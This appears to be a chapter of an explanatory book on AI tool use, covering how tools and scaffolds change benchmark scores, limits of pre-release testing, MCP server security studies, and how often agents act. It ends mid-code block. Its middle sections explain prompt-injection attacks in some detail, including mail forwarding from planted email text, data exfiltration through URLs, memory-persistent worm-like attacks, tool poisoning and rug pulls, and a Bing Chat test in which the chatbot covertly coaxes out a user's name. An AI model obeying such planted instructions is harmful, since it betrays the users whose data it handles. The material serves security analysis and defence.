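A maker can find more before release than OpenAI did in 2020. Discoveries carry over from one model to the next, so every company now knows to test arithmetic with the steps written out. A company can also hire chemists and journalists to do what the early users did for free. A few dozen well-chosen people could discover more than a large random crowd. *Application*, a chapter of von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation*, explains how a manufacturer can search for lead users systematically, and includes a study of the method at 3M.

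Agents weaken the coverage explanation considerably, because a company can have thousands of them trying prompts and combinations of tools around the clock, and no longer needs outsiders just to get a million attempts. But a million attempts by copies of one model may be highly correlated, and more attempts won't find a use that none of the copies would ever propose. The company can reduce this problem by giving its agents different models, instructions and source material, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

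Sticky information is harder for the maker to replace. An agent inside the travel site, with access to its emails and bookings, could learn what the clerk knows. But that agent would be working for the travel site, so its discoveries would still come from outside the maker. I expect outsiders' advantage to shrink most for abilities a model can show using text alone, and least for uses that depend on someone's private data, equipment or customers.

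### The same arithmetic for harmful uses

The coverage formula applies to harmful ideas as well as useful ones. If each of a million people has a 1-in-100,000 chance of trying a particular misuse, about ten will try it. People who profit from misuse also search deliberately, which raises *p*, and they have good reason to keep quiet about what they find. The spam program AkiraBot ran for months before OpenAI closed its account.

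The best-of-*n* figures should worry a defender more than a customer. A customer who gets the second-best contract tool loses very little, but a spam filter has to stop the spammers' best attempt. That attempt improves as more spammers join in, no matter how bad the average one is.

People will also disagree about which uses are harmful. Zittrain distinguishes damage to the system itself, such as a virus that wrecks the computers it runs on, from results that are good or bad only by some outside standard. For example, software for copying music is bad for publishers but welcome to many listeners. Similarly, ChatGPT's printing of paywalled articles was bad for publishers, but the subscribers who discovered it had little reason to complain.

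Opening a model gradually gives the maker time to react to what early users do, but it doesn't help much with rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 would try a particular misuse, and a company admits 10,000 people before everyone else, there is less than a one-in-ten chance that any of those early users will try it.

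## How much does tool access add to what a model can do?

Connecting a model to a search engine or a calculator changes what it can do without retraining it, but how much depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports on tests of the model before its release, describes one test in which tools doubled the model's score and another in which they made no real difference.

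### Counting the gain in training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten more points in arithmetic may be much easier to get than ten more points in history. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It measures how many times more computing power a company would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement:

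$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used to train the model, and $C'$ is the training compute a similar model would need to reach the same score without the tools.

Toolformer, the small Meta model that learned to call five tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, so on those tests the tools helped at least as much as using about 21 times the training compute. Teaching the model to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. But Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the equivalent compute multiplier there was about 1.

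Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other improvements that take little compute compared with training, such as better prompts and choosing the best of many answers. Most helped as much as using more than 5 times the training compute, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Teaching GPT-3 to browse, as in WebGPT, was worth about 13 times the training compute on one set of questions. Browsing combined with choosing the best of many answers was worth more than 220 times the training compute on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

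These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other researchers' published scores. Toolformer and GPT-3 differed in design and training data, so some of the gap between them may have nothing to do with tools. A huge ratio can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test, which may partly explain the 220. The unit also doesn't work for the jobs where tools matter most, such as operating laboratory equipment, because no amount of training would let a model do them with text alone.

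### Adding tools to a mouse and keyboard

A more direct method is to give one model the same tasks with and without tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 361 tasks on a real computer desktop, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. In one condition, the models could only click, type and scroll. In the other, they could also call any of 158 MCP tools covering seven applications. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, took at least four steps with the mouse but only one with a tool.

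The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed, averaged over three runs:

| Model | 15 steps, no MCP tools | 15 steps, MCP tools | 50 steps, no MCP tools | 50 steps, MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 14.8 |

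Tools helped most when a model was bad at using a mouse. With tools, o3 did better in 15 steps than in 50 without them. Claude was already fairly good with the mouse and gained more from the extra steps than from the tools.

The tools may have suited these tasks unusually well. Jia and colleagues made some of them by having o3 write programs to solve the benchmark's own tasks, then turning the successful programs into tools. Reviewers removed tools that were useful for only one task, but the rest probably still fitted the benchmark better than an ordinary user's tools would fit that user's work.

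Tools did not always help. Reviewers had judged that tools could save effort on 250 of the tasks. With a 50-step limit, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on these tasks fell from 12.3% to 11.7% when it had tools, and its average attempt grew from about 31 steps to 39. Tasks that needed several tools were hard even for Claude. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude never succeeded with the mouse alone and succeeded only 16.7% of the time with tools.

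Having too many tools also lowered performance. The models normally saw only the tools for the application they were using. When Jia and colleagues showed Gemini all 158, its score at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, which was still twice its score without any tools. Just reordering the tool descriptions raised the score to 22.7%, so a difference of a point or two, like Qwen's overall gain at 50 steps, doesn't mean much.

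Jia and colleagues also concluded that models use tools too rarely, because even Claude had a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3%. But this rate counts only tasks that the model completed, so it could not have exceeded Claude's accuracy of 43.3%. Among the tasks where tools could save effort, Claude used a tool in about five-sixths of those it completed, so its main problem was completing tasks.

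### Tools and current models

The models in that test are now more than a year old. Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, and Anthropic tested it both ways on several kinds of work:

| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Read specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write code for a 3D part shown in pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% |
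| ArXivMath | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about PDFs | 85.4% | 85.1% |

(BenchCAD's score measures how closely the model's part overlaps with the real one, from 0 to 1. The mathematics result is for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards.)

The two large gains came from tests where tools let the model check or measure something. For the charts, it could crop images and write code to analyse them, so it could enlarge a crowded corner of a graph instead of estimating a value from the whole picture. Using these tools was also often cheaper than having the model think for longer. For the 3D parts, it could run its code, look at the resulting shape and correct it. Without tools, it had to get the whole program right without seeing the shape.

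Search helps in a different way, by supplying missing or newer facts. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was small, perhaps because its questions were chosen to be hard to answer with a quick search. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, to stop the model from looking up the answers.

Code gives exact results in calculations where a model might make a mistake, but a model that is already good at mathematics has less to gain. The model tried each of ArXivMath's 49 problems four times, so the difference between 91.3% and 93.9% is only five correct answers out of 196.

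Tools can also store intermediate results outside the context, such as figures a model collects from forty invoices. This should help most in long tasks, but none of these five tests measures this benefit separately.

Tools added nothing to Fable 5.1's score on GDP.pdf, which may be because the model received the documents with or without them. But tools raised the older Fable 5's score on the same test from 82.7% to 87.1%. Fable 5.1 may have learned to do without tools what Fable 5 needed them for.

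A model's score without tools can be a poor predictor of its score with them. On BenchCAD, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same without tools, at 0.376 and 0.366. With tools, Fable 5 scored 0.675 and Opus 5 scored 0.821.

### Long chains of calls

Errors still compound when a model is much more reliable than it was in the days of the first plugins. Suppose a task takes 20 calls, each with a 98% chance of success, and one failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing the task is

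$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

To finish 95% of such tasks, the model would need to get each call right about 99.7% of the time.

Retries help a great deal if the host detects the failures. If it catches every failed call and the model gets one more try at each, the chance of finishing rises from 67% to 99%. If it catches only half of them, the chance rises to 81%. A rejected date is easy to catch because it produces an error message, but a search that returns the wrong customer with the same name may look like a success.

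Another option is to restart the whole task. With three independent attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, although someone still has to recognise which attempt worked. The chance that all three succeed is only 30%, which is the more useful figure for a business that needs the task done correctly every time.

In practice, a model's failures tend to recur on the same tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test with more than 600 tools across 32 applications. The model succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved about 99% of the tasks at least once and 47% all three times. It actually solved 81.5% at least once and 73.1% all three times. That means it solved 79 tasks every time, failed 20 every time and had mixed results on only nine. Retrying could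 help with those nine, but the 20 it always failed probably needed a better model, different tools or clearer instructions.

Allowing more steps within one attempt also helps only up to a point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, expects the cost per success to fall at first as a model gets a larger budget, then rise. AISI explains that beyond some point, extra steps only prolong runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from.

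### The software around the model

Two developers can give a model similar tools and still get different results, because they write different prompts and organise the work differently. Researchers call the prompts and software around the model a scaffold. One scaffold might let the model act straight away, as in ReAct, while another makes it write a plan first or has a second copy of the model check each step.

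AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024, average success on a set of software engineering tasks was almost 40% higher with the best outside scaffolds than with a very simple one. The gap has since shown signs of closing, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for either product. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR notes that people usually check in on these products as they work, whereas its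 tests run unattended.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that the choice of scaffold changed the share of tasks a model solved by at most 8 percentage points. However, some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

The choice of scaffold can matter more outside coding. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs interrupted by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

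Part of Starace's gap may come from the tools, because the ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the other two had web search and a text editor. Tools could also help explain why coding studies find smaller differences between scaffolds. Almost any coding scaffold lets the model run commands and edit files, and those two abilities may matter more than how the scaffold organises the work.

The token budget also affects what a model can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes tests in which the institute varied how many tokens a model could use. On software engineering tasks, success rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million tokens to ten million. On a medical test, extra tokens soon stopped helping. Larger budgets helped most when a model could check its own work, for example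 by running code, so a tool and a large budget can help more together than either does alone.

### What a test before release can establish

A company that tests a model before release learns what the model can do with one set of tools, one scaffold and one budget. Even the format of the input can change the result. Fable 5 scored 57.9% on a set of questions about old US Treasury documents when the company that made the test supplied the documents as images. The same underlying model scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied extracted text instead.

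AISI stated the conditions when it estimated how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 performs cyber tasks. In its setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated that the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in its test. Without these conditions, a reader could easily mistake the result for the model's limit. According to The Decoder, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks one current model could handle from about 40 minutes of human work to four hours.

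A low score can also come from a mistake in the test. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that software bugs, or a setup that hasn't been adapted enough to the model, can hide what the model can do. When METR read through failed runs, it found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

This matters most for dangerous abilities. A company may release a model because it failed a test that it would have passed with better tools. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best tools and techniques available, then leaving a safety margin for later improvements. Anthropic's 2023 policy had such a margin. Under it, a model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded one time in ten, and reached the danger threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

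The coding results offer some support for this approach. If METR's general scaffolds do as well as products that companies have spent years refining, a careful tester can probably find most of what outsiders would gain from better scaffolds. Testers can also include code execution and web search from the start, which would have revealed the large gains on charts and 3D parts.

Choosing a margin for tools that the tester doesn't have is much harder. Fable 5.1 gained 44 points from tools on one test and nothing on another. A margin large enough for the first test would greatly overstate the model's danger on the second, and could delay a harmless release. Outsiders may also connect the model to a chemist's equipment or a company's private database, and the tester can't measure what it would do with either.

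Strong testing and a safety margin therefore protect better against improved prompts and scaffolds than against new kinds of tools, so the company needs to test the model again when such tools appear. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a smaller margin if it monitored how people used the model through its API and restricted risky uses.

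## What goes wrong when a connected model reads outside data?

A search tool helps a model because the model uses the results. If a web page lists a flight as cancelled, the model can suggest another one. Using outside text also makes prompt injection possible. A stranger can put instructions in a web page, an email or any other text that the model reads as data, and the model may follow them.

### One stream of text

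Most software keeps commands separate from data. If someone using the to-do manager adds a task called "delete all my tasks", the program stores those words as a title and deletes nothing. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the whole context, from the developer's instructions to the tool results, as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part came from, and companies train models to be wary of instructions in tool results, but this training only makes a model less likely to follow them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

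Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as their name, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately. Willison wrote in June 2025 that nobody yet had a completely reliable fix for prompt injection. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, but the victim of prompt injection is usually the user.

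Suppose an assistant has one tool for reading a user's email and another for sending it, and the user asks for a summary of her morning messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage asking the assistant to send some of her other mail to an address the stranger controls. The host adds this message to the context as an ordinary tool result. If the model treats the passage as a request, it writes a call to the sending tool. The call fits the tool's schema, and the mail service accepts the user's credentials because they are genuine. The stranger gets her mail without stealing a password or breaking into a computer.

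In computer security, the assistant in this example is a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The idea is older than chatbots, and Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* gives the example of a web page that makes a visitor's browser send a hidden request to the visitor's home router, changing its firewall settings. The page's owner can't reach the router directly, so the attack goes through the browser, just as the stranger goes through the assistant to get into the user's mailbox.

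Checking the assistant's credentials therefore doesn't help. Asking the user to approve the email could help if she reads it first, but many hosts never request approval.

### Three conditions for stealing data

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an assistant that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An email account supplies all three, because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. GitHub's official MCP server also supplied all three, since it could open private code, read comments that anyone could post, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

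The way out is the easiest of the three to overlook. To fetch a web page, a program has to send the page's address to the site, and the address can contain data. If a model adds a customer's name to the end of an address and requests the page, the site's owner receives the name. Data can leak in the same way when an image loads or the user clicks a link. The limits on ChatGPT's early browsing plugin did not prevent this kind of leak.

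By mid-2025 Willison had collected reports of this kind of attack on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack, Google's Bard and Claude's iPhone app. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the route the researcher had used to get data out. That stops the theft, but the model may still follow a stranger's instructions.

Other kinds of harm don't need all three conditions. An attacker who wants a chatbot to give a false summary of a document only has to get text into the document. An attacker who wants an assistant to delete files also needs the assistant to have a tool that deletes them, but doesn't need a way to get data out.

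### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these attacks in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They called them "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model. They built a chat program on OpenAI's models and gave it imitation tools for web search, email, an address book and long-term memory. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in a browser. To avoid affecting other people, they put the hidden instructions in pages stored on their own computers.

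In one Bing Chat test, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The hidden text told the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't explain how. After answering, the chatbot asked about the user's plans and job. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link containing a code based on it.

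Bing's filters ended the chat if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but similar prompts worked when they were placed in a web page. In other tests, hidden text got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and to avoid using *The New York Times* as a source.

Two tests with the imitation tools were more worrying for the future. In one, instructions in an email got the model to forward them to people in the user's address book, so the attack could spread from one assistant to another like a computer worm. In the other, the model saved part of the attack in its long-term memory. After the researchers reset the program, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, which triggered the attack again.

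Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks worked. They noted that their prompts often succeeded on the first try, even with spelling mistakes, which suggests that the attacks were easy in 2023. But their chat program lacked the defences that a commercial product might have. Attacks on GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

They could not test ChatGPT's plugins because they didn't have access, but OpenAI had done its own tests before the public could use plugins. When it announced plugins in March 2023, OpenAI disclosed that its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, get around safety restrictions, and misuse the information they received.

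### Several plugins in one conversation

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that two ChatGPT plugins could leak a user's email (Willison 2023, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*). ChatGPT opened a web page with the WebPilot plugin, and instructions in the page got it to fetch the user's latest email through the Zapier plugin. ChatGPT then put the information in a web address and used WebPilot again to send it out.

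WebPilot supplied the untrusted content and a way to send data out, but it had no access to email. Zapier supplied that private data. A reviewer who tested WebPilot alone could have correctly concluded that it had no private data to leak.

Every added plugin makes a dangerous combination more likely. Suppose each plugin has a 30% chance of meeting each of Willison's three conditions, independently of the others. The chance that *n* plugins meet all three between them is

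$$(1-0.7^n)^3$$

The chance is about 3% with one plugin, 13% with two, 58% with five and 92% with ten. The 30% figure is invented, and real plugins' abilities aren't independent (an email plugin can meet all three conditions alone), but the chance would rise quickly with more plugins under most assumptions.

ChatGPT's design added to the problem because all the plugins a user had switched on shared one conversation. This let ChatGPT find a flight with one plugin and a hotel near the airport with another, but it also let one plugin's text influence how the model used the others. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, studied the risks in 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, plus a few later ones. They listed the ways plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, then read each plugin's manifest and list of operations for signs of those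 attacks. They installed and tested the plugins that looked risky.

| What the plugin's design could allow | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulating users, for example with misleading recommendations | 37 |
| Collecting excessive personal data | 35 |
| Taking over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capturing requests on a whole topic | 14 |
| Capturing requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
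| Taking control of the model's behaviour for a whole session | 6 |

These are counts of risky designs, which may result from bugs or carelessness. For example, the description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to reply only in English. When a user who had switched AMZPRO on wrote in Urdu, ChatGPT replied in English even though it never called the plugin. The developer probably just wanted English listings, but a hostile developer could have used the same method to give ChatGPT a more harmful instruction.

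Expedia wrote in its plugin's description that ChatGPT should use the plugin for any travel question. When Iqbal and colleagues also switched on two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their requests to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. They reported their findings to OpenAI in 2023, and it replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. OpenAI's current rules forbid such descriptions.

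### ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's newer connected apps had similar weaknesses. In September 2025 Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, reported to OpenAI a set of flaws that Radware named ZombieAgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal sensitive data from services that people had connected to ChatGPT, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Some versions of the attack were "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

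Radware's ZombieAgent attack used the methods from both of the more worrying 2023 tests against a real product. SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that Radware could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* adds that the attack could spread like a worm and that OpenAI fixed the flaws on December 16, 2025. Radware published its account on January 8, 2026.

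OpenAI had already fixed a similar flaw that summer, which Radware had found and named ShadowLeak. An email with hidden text, such as white letters on a white background, could get ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to leak data from a user's Gmail inbox. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Babo's report the following month suggests that fixing one attack can leave the underlying weakness in place.

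Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, so they establish that the thefts were possible, but not that criminals carried them out.

### Poisoned descriptions and changed servers

An attacker who offers a tool can hide malicious instructions in its description, which the host puts into the context, so there is no need to plant text in somebody's email. This is called tool poisoning. A description can affect the model even if the user never uses the tool, as AMZPRO showed by accident. For instance, a currency converter's description could contain instructions for using the user's email tool.

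*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP applications against four kinds of tool poisoning. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions for suspicious instructions before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and a programming assistant called Cline asked the user to approve each call, but the user had to scroll sideways in the approval box to see all of a long value. Someone who approves dozens of calls a day could easily miss stolen data at the far end. Six of the applications used the same model but gave different levels of protection, so the host application matters as well as the model.

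Models did little to resist poisoned descriptions in a separate test that Huang and colleagues describe, which covered 20 models and used tools from 45 live MCP servers. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 72.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. Both models are old now, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

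The operator of a remote server can change a tool's description, or the program behind it, after a user has read the description and connected the tool. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when an operator gains people's trust and then makes the server malicious. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically, or to prove that its content is still what the user approved. Without such proof, users are in practice relying on the server's address.

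*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) surveyed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or internet address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the names and identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

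The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because about nine in ten of those servers had rewritten their description, and a rewrite could be as minor as fixing a typo. At least half of the servers that changed at all first did so on the day they appeared, which looks more like developers fixing mistakes than attackers waiting to gain trust.

The most serious change Kraishan could detect was a server's move to a different host computer under the same registered name. This happened with 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions. Kraishan is sure that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so the census could not detect a server that kept its address but changed what its tools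 did.

### Flaws are not attacks

Several studies have tried to measure how many MCP servers have security problems. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,899 open-source servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for live servers on the internet and tested whether they checked who was calling. The table compares their results with those of Kraishan, who also scanned source code.

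| Study | Sample | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | 7.2% | General security flaws |
| Hasan and colleagues | The same servers | 5.5% | Signs of tool poisoning |
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 servers | 0% | Openly visible tool poisoning |
| Kraishan | The same servers | About 7.6% | Serious flaws of any kind, after correction for false alarms |
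| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | Tools open to anyone, with no login |
| Zhou and colleagues | 119 servers with a standard login system | 100% | At least one flaw in the login process |

The two results for tool poisoning differ by far too much to be chance. If 5.5% of servers were poisoned, Kraishan's scan should have found nearly 800, but it found none. The studies must have used different definitions, or very different detection methods or collections of servers. Kraishan's scanner looked for known patterns of wording, so it would miss disguised instructions. A scanner can also flag harmless text. When Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real problems, and for one type of flaw only 17% were. Neither study gives a good estimate of how many servers attack their users.

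The 40.55% figure also needs careful interpretation, because a server without a login may have nothing worth protecting. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company that had meant to use it only internally. Without prompt injection or even a language model, anyone who found that server could search more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses.

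*Exposed by Design* (2026) gives a much higher figure: 91.8% of the live servers it audited did not use OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets people give one service access to their account on another without sharing a password. But a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, and a little over two-fifths of those used a key or something similar. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the samples.

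Using OAuth doesn't make a server safe, as the last row of the table shows. Of the 119 servers, 114 let anyone register a new application and choose where the login system would send its access codes. An attacker could register an application and send a user a link to the service's real login page. If the user followed the link and approved the request, the attacker would receive the code that opens the user's account. The researchers confirmed the flaws using only their own accounts.

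Zhou and colleagues chose the 119 servers from 2,428 that used OAuth, keeping only those that registered new applications automatically and that they could test from start to finish. This nonrandom sample excludes servers with stricter registration, which may be more secure.

Individually confirmed and published flaws are much rarer. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected only 24, although it rated 14 of them critical. This surely undercounts the real flaws, since someone has to find, confirm and report each one, while raw scanner counts are often too high.

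### What the other company receives

People can lose some privacy by connecting an account, even if there is no attack and every server works properly. Suppose a user writes: "My father has died and I need to get from Oslo to Lisbon by Friday. I can't spend more than 4,000 kroner." A flight tool needs the two cities and the date. If its schema also includes a field for the full request, the model may also send the travel company her budget and the news of her father's death. The schema would look ordinary, and she might never see what the model sent.

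In 2023, ChatGPT could also add details that weren't in the user's message, such as their country and state. OpenAI limited tracking by giving plugins an identifier for each user that lasted no more than a day and didn't carry over to other chats. But if a plugin required people to log in, its developer could link their requests to an email address and recognise them when they returned. Iqbal and colleagues point out that developers could then combine their records to build fuller profiles, as advertising companies do on the web.

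Some plugins needed a lot of text to work. PDF Exporter turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files, so it had to receive the conversations. When the researchers tested it with a chat that contained login details, ChatGPT sent those as well. The developer stated in the privacy policy that the plugin did not collect, store or share personal information. The developer may well have deleted everything straight away, but users could not check this.

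Two other plugins helped people manage remote computers. One prompted users for a password or private key, and the other prompted them to add the plugin's own key to the computer's list of accepted keys. Either plugin's developer, or anyone who broke into that developer's systems, could then have logged in and taken full control of the users' computers.

Even narrow requests can reveal a lot over time. A pharmacy tool that receives only medicine names can infer that someone has diabetes. Huang and colleagues describe research in which an MCP server inferred private information from the pattern of calls it received, without access to the underlying data.

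Information also flows to the chatbot company. When a user connects her email, the messages the model reads pass through the company's systems, including what was written by friends and colleagues who did not agree to the connection and may not know about it. If she disconnects the account, the chatbot can no longer fetch new messages, but that alone doesn't delete what the chatbot company or the email provider has already received.

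## What goes wrong when a model can act and run code?

A model that can act may do damage even if nobody has planted instructions in what it reads. It can misunderstand a request and delete the wrong file, or do exactly what a criminal asks. The scale of the problem depends partly on how much connected models act. Two studies from 2026 measured this in different ways.

### How often models act

Stein counted 177,436 tools from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The first search found 73,338 possible servers. After Stein removed duplicates, servers with no stars on GitHub and entries that weren't servers, 19,388 were left.

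Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each tool as one that reads, computes or acts. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Agreement was lower, at 72%, on whether a server was narrow or general.

About 67% of the tools were for software development and other IT work. Only 36% of all the tools took actions, but their share of estimated use had reached 65% by February 2026. People seem to have installed these tools much more readily than tools that only read.

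Downloads are a rough guide to use, and Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while someone who switches on a ready-made connector in Claude downloads nothing. Stein also counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling would therefore add several action "uses" with each download, even if the model only read a page.

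Downloads grew too much for these problems to account for the increase. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so use of action tools would have grown enormously even if their share had stayed the same.

Most of these actions have moderate stakes, but finance has more tools for high-stakes work than we would expect from Stein's overall pattern. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same 13 months. This 34-fold increase was roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in the number of public tools.

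Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call in context and judged how risky it was, whether a person was involved, and whether the result could be undone. At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, appeared to be present in 80% of calls, and a person appeared to be involved in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible.

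A rate of 0.8% means 8,000 irreversible actions per million calls. If every call were equally likely to be irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But these actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as sending email to customers, and most coding sessions may contain none.

The headline figures also don't show how many irreversible calls had no apparent human involvement. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in other calls, about 2,200 of every million calls would be both irreversible and without apparent human involvement. The real number could be lower, because people may watch these actions more closely, or higher, because companies often automate email so that nobody has to watch it.

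Claude's judgements are imperfect too. When Anthropic checked some by hand, Claude's findings of no human involvement were almost always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Claude can't see them. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test.

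People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, but only 67% for the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

Whether an action can be undone is also a poor guide to how bad it is. Nobody can unsend a polite email to a customer, but it does no harm. Deleting a company's database is a disaster if there is no backup, but may take only a few hours to fix if there is one. A model reading a single tool call often can't determine whether a backup exists.

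### One tool in place of thousands

The to-do manager's `add_todo` tool can only add a task. In the worst case, a confused model fills the list with nonsense. Suppose the developer replaces it with a general tool, `run_sql`, which sends any command to the database behind the list. The model could then write either of these calls:

```json
{"name": "run_sql",
 "arguments": {"query": "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tasks WHERE status = 'done'"}}

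{"name": "run_sql",
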